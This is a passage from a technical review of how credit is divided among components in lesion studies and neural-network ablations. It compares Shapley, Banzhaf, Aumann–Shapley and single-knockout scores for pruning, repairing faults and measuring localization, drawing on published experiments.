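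Sarpong and Commey list other paths proposed for images, which adapt to the model, gradually remove blur, or follow a generative model. For components, the path could follow the typical course of a disease. Efficiency and the dummy axiom hold on any path, but symmetry may not, so two components with the same role could get different values because the disease reaches one first.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason as in mean ablation. The formula multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, even if it helps the model recognize a blackbird.

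Redundancy causes a more serious difficulty. If the better of two components determines performance, then f = max(x₁, x₂). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that this function's partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the diagonal. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation gives each component ½. Haimanko's extension of the rule gives the same result. It measures sensitivities in random directions just off the diagonal and covers piecewise linear functions and many convex ones.

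But the answer is ½ only if the levels are exactly equal. If component 1 ends at 1 and component 2 at 0.99, component 1 has the higher level along the whole path and gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley values would be 0.505 and 0.495. If the levels are swapped, component 2 gets all the credit. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with such kinks. An almost perfect backup can therefore look like a dummy, which makes the straight path a poor choice for systems with backup components.

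Jumps in performance are also a problem. The derivative of a pass-or-fail score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so the integral omits the entire improvement. Fixed costs cause a similar problem in economics, and *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* changes the axioms to handle them. In ablation experiments, it is usually simpler to use a graded score.

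### How lesion studies handle partial damage

MSA needs performance scores for combinations in which each region is either intact or destroyed, so stroke researchers have to convert partial damage to one or the other. One option is to set a threshold at the region's median damage. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) calculate this median from the patients with any damage in that region. Damage slightly above the median then counts as complete destruction, and damage slightly below it counts as none.

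The resulting values depend on how severe the lesions in the sample are. The table shows this for two regions with f = x₁x₂², assuming for simplicity that every region labelled as lesioned has the stated intactness and every other region is undamaged.

| Region 1 when lesioned | Region 2 when lesioned | Share of region 1 | Share of region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
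| 0.9 | 0.9 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 76% | 24% |

With mild lesions of equal size, the shares approach those of the Aumann–Shapley value. In the last row, region 1 ranks first only because strokes damage it more heavily. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same function, even if both had enough data to measure every combination.

Zavaglia and colleagues tested MSA on simulated functions combined with the real lesions of 581 stroke patients. They divided the brain into 41 areas, one or two of which determined performance, and measured accuracy as the proportion of areas that MSA correctly classified as contributing or not.

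| How two areas produce the function | All-or-none damage | Graded damage |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 100% | 59% |
| Redundancy | 93% | 64% |
| Mutual inhibition | 95% | 94% |

In the graded synergy model, performance was the product of the two areas' intactness levels. MSA always found both areas but also gave nonzero values to about half of the others. The accuracy makes this look worse than it was, because any nonzero value counted as an error, even though the spurious values made up only 18% of the total. In the graded redundancy model, performance was the average of the two levels, so neither area could replace the other.

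The good results for all-or-none damage do not show that thresholding is harmless, because performance in those simulations switched at the same threshold the analysis used. When performance was graded, MSA received graded lesions, so the comparison does not measure what an analyst loses by thresholding gradual damage.

The results for mutual inhibition are also puzzling. In that model, performance is normal if both areas are equally damaged and falls if only one is. Each area therefore helps when the other is intact and harms when it is not, so the exact Shapley values of both are zero. MSA probably detected the areas because errors in sampling and prediction kept these effects from cancelling exactly. The Aumann–Shapley values are also zero, since damaging both areas equally never lowers performance.

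The study of nerve-fibre bundles used no threshold for lesions. The researchers trained a classifier on the percentage of damage to each bundle, then used it to predict the all-or-none combinations. Its accuracy on held-out patients' scores was 91%, 75% and 68% on the three tests, where chance would give about 50%. But this check covered only partial lesions, whereas MSA needed predictions for bundles that were entirely destroyed.

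The researchers applied a cut-off to the test scores. In one test, patients had to find 15 drawings of bells on each side of a page, and a difference of more than two between the sides counted as pathological. One patient found none on the left and 13 on the right, and another found 12 on the left and 15 on the right. Both got the same score, although the first had a far more severe deficit. A patient who found 15 and 13 counted as normal.

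With finer scores, researchers could fit a smooth function to the graded data and calculate Aumann–Shapley values, but the full diagonal would again require predictions for brains with every region destroyed. A path from one patient's actual damage to the intact brain would avoid this. If both regions in the example were half intact, the patient would have lost 0.875 of normal performance, and the straight path would divide this loss into 0.29 for region 1 and 0.58 for region 2. A region the stroke had spared would get zero, which is right when the question is what caused this patient's deficit.

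## Which rule fits pruning, repair and localization

Researchers often want to act on the scores they give to components. Some want to prune a network, permanently deleting components to make it smaller and faster. Others want to repair a fault by removing its cause, or to find out whether a function depends on a few components or many. A score that works for one of these purposes can mislead for another, even in a system of three components.

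### Pruning three components

Suppose A and B are copies that together add 1 to performance, even if only one is intact, and C always adds 0.4. The intact system has a performance of 1.4. The table shows what remains if an engineer removes the components with the lowest scores.

| Rule | A and B | C | Left after removing one | Left after removing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-knockout effect | 0 each | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
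| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, t = ⅔ | 0.33 each | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, t = ⅓ | 0.67 each | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best possible choice | | | 1.4 | 1.0 |

An engineer who can remove only one component should remove a copy, because the other copy does the same work. Single knockouts lead to this choice, but following the Shapley ranking would mean removing C. An engineer who has to remove two components should remove C and one copy. Here the Shapley ranking gives the right choice, while following single knockouts would mean removing both copies, because removing either one alone had no effect.

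The Shapley value gives each copy credit for the states in which the other is missing. Those states don't matter if the engineer removes only one component, but they do if the engineer removes two. So the right score depends on how many components the engineer plans to remove. In this example, the weighted Banzhaf value is right in both cases if t is the fraction of components that will remain, which is ⅔ after removing one and ⅓ after removing two.

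Removing B first, then C, then A would also get both cases right. But a symmetric rule can't produce this order, because it must give A and B the same number, which puts C above both or below both. The engineer can find the order by recalculating the single-knockout effects after each removal. Once B is removed, A's effect rises from 0 to 1, so C goes next.

### When no ranking works

In some systems, no single order of removal is best for every number of components removed. Suppose X adds 0.3, while Y and Z add 0.5 together and nothing separately. The best single removal is X, which leaves 0.5. The best pair to remove is Y and Z, which leaves 0.3, while removing X and either of the others leaves nothing. The best pair doesn't include X, so no ranking can give both. Recalculating after each step doesn't help, because the first step already removes X. Adamczewski and colleagues make the same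 point about network layers: if node 5 is the best one to remove and nodes 2 and 7 are the best two, any fixed ranking gets at least one of these wrong.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) discusses an example of this with data. The quantity to predict is the sum of three independent features plus some noise. A fourth feature, Z, is the sum of the same three features plus its own noise. If performance is the share of variance that a set of features explains, Z has a Shapley value of 0.26 and each of the others has 0.16. Someone who keeps the top three features would therefore keep Z and two of the originals.

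Under their assumptions, that choice explains 62.5% of the variance, while the three original features explain 75%. But Z is the best choice for someone who can keep only one feature, since it explains 56% alone and each original explains 25%. Fryer and colleagues count Z's high rank as a failure. They prefer SAGE, a Shapley-based method that attributes a trained model's loss to its features, because it ranked Z last in their simulation, but that ranking would be just as wrong for someone keeping a single feature.

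### How the axioms can work against selection

Fryer and colleagues argue that the axioms do not guarantee that the Shapley value suits feature selection, and sometimes imply that it does not. They object to efficiency because it makes the values add up to the performance of the full set. If some features do harm, a smaller set performs better, and the person selecting features cares about that set. Symmetry is a problem when two features are nearly identical, because both get about the same credit even though keeping one makes the other unnecessary.

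The dummy axiom also has limited use for selection. In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi, and the fare is 3, 7 or 10 depending on who travels farthest. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The first two passengers are not dummies, because they would pay for a shorter ride without the third. But once the third passenger is in the taxi, adding them does not raise the fare. Similarly, a component can have a positive Shapley value and still be unnecessary in every set that an engineer would consider keeping.

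In another example, players 2 and 3 each earn 7 alone, and together they also earn 7. Player 1 earns nothing alone but raises any team it joins to 10. The Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 4. Removing player 1, the lowest-ranked, leaves a pair that earns 7, while removing either of the others would leave a pair that earns 10. Fryer and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the large weight that the Shapley value gives to very small sets, where player 1 does badly.

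This is only part of the explanation. If player 1 also earned 3 alone, the values would be 3, 3.5 and 3.5, and the Shapley ranking would still remove player 1. The larger problem is again that each of the two interchangeable players gets credit for states in which the other is missing. Adjusting t to the number of removals does not reliably fix this. With t = ⅔, the weighted Banzhaf values are 2.67 for player 1 and 3 for each of the others, so player 1 would again be removed by mistake.

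### Pruning experiments

Researchers have tested Shapley pruning mostly against scores that need less computation and use no ablation. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, begin with a four-unit network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Two units are mirror images of each other, each active for half of the inputs. The third is always active, and the fourth has no effect on the output. They expect a good score to be zero for the fourth unit, positive and equal for the mirror images, and highest for the third.

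The two scores based on weight size or frequency of activity gave credit to the useless unit. Two gradient-based scores gave useful units zero, since the network makes no errors and small changes barely affect its loss. Of the scores Ancona and colleagues compared, only the Shapley value met all the requirements. They did not include single knockouts, which also meet them. Removing the units one at a time raises the mean squared error by 2.1, 2.1, 29.2 and 0. The example therefore supports ablation, not the Shapley value in particular.

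Their main experiments used VGG16, an image classifier. They removed the filters of each layer in order of score, lowest first, and measured the average increase in loss. On the CIFAR-10 images, the increase was 0.31 for the Shapley ranking, 0.47 for the best of the other four scores and 0.48 for random removal. They also pruned filters from all but the earliest layers without retraining, using only 100 images to compute the scores. The Shapley ranking did best on both datasets at both levels of pruning, while the runner-up varied.

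But Ancona and colleagues ranked each unit by its mean Shapley value over the images plus twice the standard deviation, rather than by the mean alone. Some units were very useful for certain images and harmful for others, so their mean was low. They found that adding the standard deviation gave significantly better results. The resulting score satisfies neither efficiency nor additivity, so the method's success is weak evidence for those two axioms.

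The gap between the scores also narrowed as more data became available for retraining. If retraining can repair almost any damage, it matters little which components an engineer removes.

Adamczewski and colleagues compared the Shapley value with single knockouts. They used the first two layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, which have 10 and 20 nodes. For each set size from one to five nodes, they found the best set to keep and the best set to remove, then scored how well each method's ranking matched these sets, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

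| Ranking | Keep, 10 nodes | Keep, 20 nodes | Remove, 10 nodes | Remove, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single knockouts | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.69 | not computed | 0.94 | not computed |
| Shapley value, sampled orders | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Best possible ranking | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Even the best possible ranking scores below 1 in three of the four columns, so the problem with X, Y and Z also occurs in trained networks. The Shapley ranking has a clear advantage only for choosing which of the 20 nodes to keep. This agrees with the example of A, B and C, where the Shapley value was better for choosing which single component to keep. In the smaller layer, single knockouts did about as well as the exact Shapley value. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that larger layers contain more redundancy, which single knockouts cannot detect. The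 measure also somewhat understates the quality of all rankings, because it counts keeping the other of two identical nodes as a mistake.

Adamczewski and colleagues retrained larger networks after pruning them and compared the results with published methods. They reduced VGG-16 from 15 million parameters to 3.7 million, which raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 5.36% to 5.67%. The closest competing method had an error of 5.72% with slightly more parameters. On ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, their method had an error of 25.20% with 58% less computation, but another method had an error of 23.85% with 55% less. They reported results for the best of three ways of approximating the Shapley value. The retraining also makes it hard to know how much the ranking mattered. Neither pruning study tested the Banzhaf value.

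### Finding the most critical components

*Neuron Shapley* uses the scores for the opposite purpose, to find the components whose removal does the most damage. It ranks the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Reducing accuracy to chance required removing 30 filters with the Shapley ranking and about twice as many with conductance, the gradient-based score for neurons.

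They also looked for filters that matter for one class of image, such as zebras or carousels. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their contribution to recognizing the class. Removing the top 40 severely impaired recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was more effective than rankings by single knockouts, weight size or strength of response. This would make sense if the filters for a class have backups, because removing one filter at a time would then have little effect.

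In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues applied a similar test to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight subnetworks, called experts. The model uses two experts per layer for each piece of text. They estimated the Shapley values of all 256 experts for simple tasks, including arithmetic with large numbers. Then they removed experts in order of contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The intact model scores about 65% on it.

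Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy. Removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%, and removing a single top-ranked expert reduced it by about as much. Without the top 40, the model solved no problems. So the values computed on plain arithmetic also indicated which experts mattered for word problems, at least at the extremes of the ranking. Removing one particular expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect.

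That expert would also have stood out in single knockouts. Dixit and colleagues did not report how a single-knockout ranking of all the experts would have performed. Their Shapley calculation used 1,000 orders and took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Each order requires about as many measurements as ablating every expert once, so the single knockouts would have taken roughly 13 minutes at the same speed.

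### Repairing a fault

Repair starts from a faulty system, so the relevant comparison is between that system before and after a proposed change. If the change is to remove one component, that component's single-knockout effect is the difference between the two. The Shapley value also includes the component's effect in systems with many other components missing, which nobody intends to build.

In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, the two scores lead to different repairs. Removing the input with the strongly negative Shapley value would not improve play in the intact network, whereas removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 would. But if the network had already lost neuron 0's self-connection, removing the input with the negative Shapley value would restore normal play. An experimenter could find that repair by running the single knockouts on the network without the self-connection.

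Even so, *Neuron Shapley* reports some successful repairs, including one to the gender classifier, which had been much less accurate for black women. The researchers calculated each filter's contribution to accuracy on photographs representing four groups equally, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% for black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average. Accuracy on the original type of photograph fell only a little. When they used conductance to choose the filters instead, they removed 105 and average accuracy reached 88.7%.

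A second repair targeted filters that an attacker could exploit by making tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. The performance function was the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, a similar reduction required removing 20 filters and lowered accuracy to 53.2%. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing could design a new attack that works.

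Additivity is useful for repairs of this kind because an engineer who cares more about accuracy can change the weighting without running new ablations. Single-knockout effects have the same advantage. The study didn't compare the two scores for either repair, so it doesn't show that the extra computation was necessary.

Ancona and colleagues tested whether negative Shapley values identify harmful units in untrained networks. They removed every unit with a negative average value and left the other weights at their random initial values. The best of these networks classified 50% of handwritten digits correctly, up from about 10%. Removing many harmful units at once can help, although the sum of their Shapley values does not predict by how much.

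The effect of removing a function depends on the rest of the network. Dixit and colleagues grouped the filters of a face generator by the parts of the image to which they contributed, then removed them in groups. Removing the filters for brown hair turned a brown-haired face blond, and removing those for teeth turned an open smile into a closed one. But removing the filters for both eyes and teeth produced a dark patch around the eye. The Shapley maps correctly located these features but could not be used to predict what would replace them.

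When a repair changes a component instead of removing it, localization is an even poorer guide to where to make the repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) changed facts in a language model by editing the weights of one layer, and compared the success of these edits with the results of causal tracing, which restores parts of the model's normal activity while it processes a corrupted input. The layers where tracing located a fact were not reliably the best layers to edit, so an engineer has to try an edit to find out whether it works. This result is less surprising given that tracing measures how well existing activity restores an answer, whereas an edit creates new activity.

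### Measuring how localized a function is

For localization, the Shapley value has a better case. To determine whether a function is concentrated in a few components, an experimenter needs to know how the total is divided, and efficiency and symmetry are reasonable requirements for such a division. Dixit and colleagues summarize the values in an index of distributed computation:

D = −(1/log n) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = φᵢ²/Σφⱼ².

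The index D is 0 if one component has all the credit and 1 if all components have equal shares. In networks trained to recognize digits, D was higher for the digit 9 than for the digit 1. It was also higher in networks trained without regularization, and it fell as the networks grew.

Comparing D between networks of different sizes requires care, because log n increases with every component the experimenter lists. For the four genes in the compact yeast function, D is 0.77. Adding *CTF18* as a fifth gene with a value of zero lowers D to 0.66, even though the other genes share the function as before. An alternative is the exponential of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which can be read as an effective number of components and is 2.9 with or without *CTF18*.

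The index also cannot show whether a function would survive damage, because ten spare components and ten essential ones have the same Shapley values and therefore the same D of 1. Dixit and colleagues regard networks with distributed contributions as more robust, but their evidence comes from removing several neurons together, not from D. In networks of 200 neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance with regularization but only to 50% without it.

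An estimate of localization is useful only if the method finds the right components. The 2024 simulations by Zavaglia and colleagues could test this because the researchers knew which brain areas determined performance. When only one area did, MSA correctly classified 100% of areas as contributing or not if the damage was all-or-none, and 95% if it was graded. Two methods that examine each area separately classified fewer than half correctly, because strokes often damage neighbouring areas together and these methods then credit the responsible area's neighbours too.

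However, a method without Shapley values did about as well. It trains a predictor on all areas, then measures how much the prediction error increases when it leaves one area out of the data. In six of the eight simulations without noise, this method assigned less credit to the wrong areas than MSA did, and in the other two it assigned no more. For redundant pairs with all-or-none damage, it misplaced 1% of the credit, while MSA misplaced 12%. Leaving out an area works better here than a single knockout would, because the patients have many different combinations of lesions. Some have damage in both redundant areas, so the predictor still needs data on each.

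Noise made MSA's division of credit less reliable. For redundant pairs, the share of credit that went to the wrong areas rose from 12% to 23% with 10% noise and to 53% with 50% noise. The reported accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in both noisy cases, but Zavaglia and colleagues ignored contributions below a small cut-off only in these simulations. Accuracy is also difficult to reconcile with the share of misplaced credit, since the leave-one-out method had an accuracy of 100% while misplacing about 95% of the credit. It does seem clear that MSA credits uninvolved areas when there is noise. A function that depends on two areas may then look widely distributed, so researchers should be cautious about concluding from clinical data that a function is not localized.

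The table lists suitable rules for these and other questions about components.

| Question | Suitable rule | Axioms needed | Axioms to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one component can go at least cost? | Single-knockout effect | Dummy | Efficiency |
| Which several components can go at least cost? | Joint ablation of candidate sets | None | All four, because the scores belong to sets |
| Which removal repairs a fault? | Effect of the removal on the faulty system, including its other tasks | Dummy; additivity if tasks are weighed against each other | Efficiency |
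| How is a function divided among components? | Shapley value, with joint ablation to test for backups | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy; additivity if tasks are combined | None |
| How much does a component matter when the others fail at random? | Weighted Banzhaf value, with t as the chance that each is intact | Symmetry, dummy, additivity | Efficiency |
| What can a component do, whether or not it has a backup? | Largest marginal contribution | Symmetry, dummy | Efficiency, additivity |
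| How is a function divided among groups, and then within them? | Owen value | Efficiency, dummy, additivity | Symmetry between members of different groups |
| How is a function divided when all components weaken together? | Aumann–Shapley value | All four, with consistency and rescaling | None |
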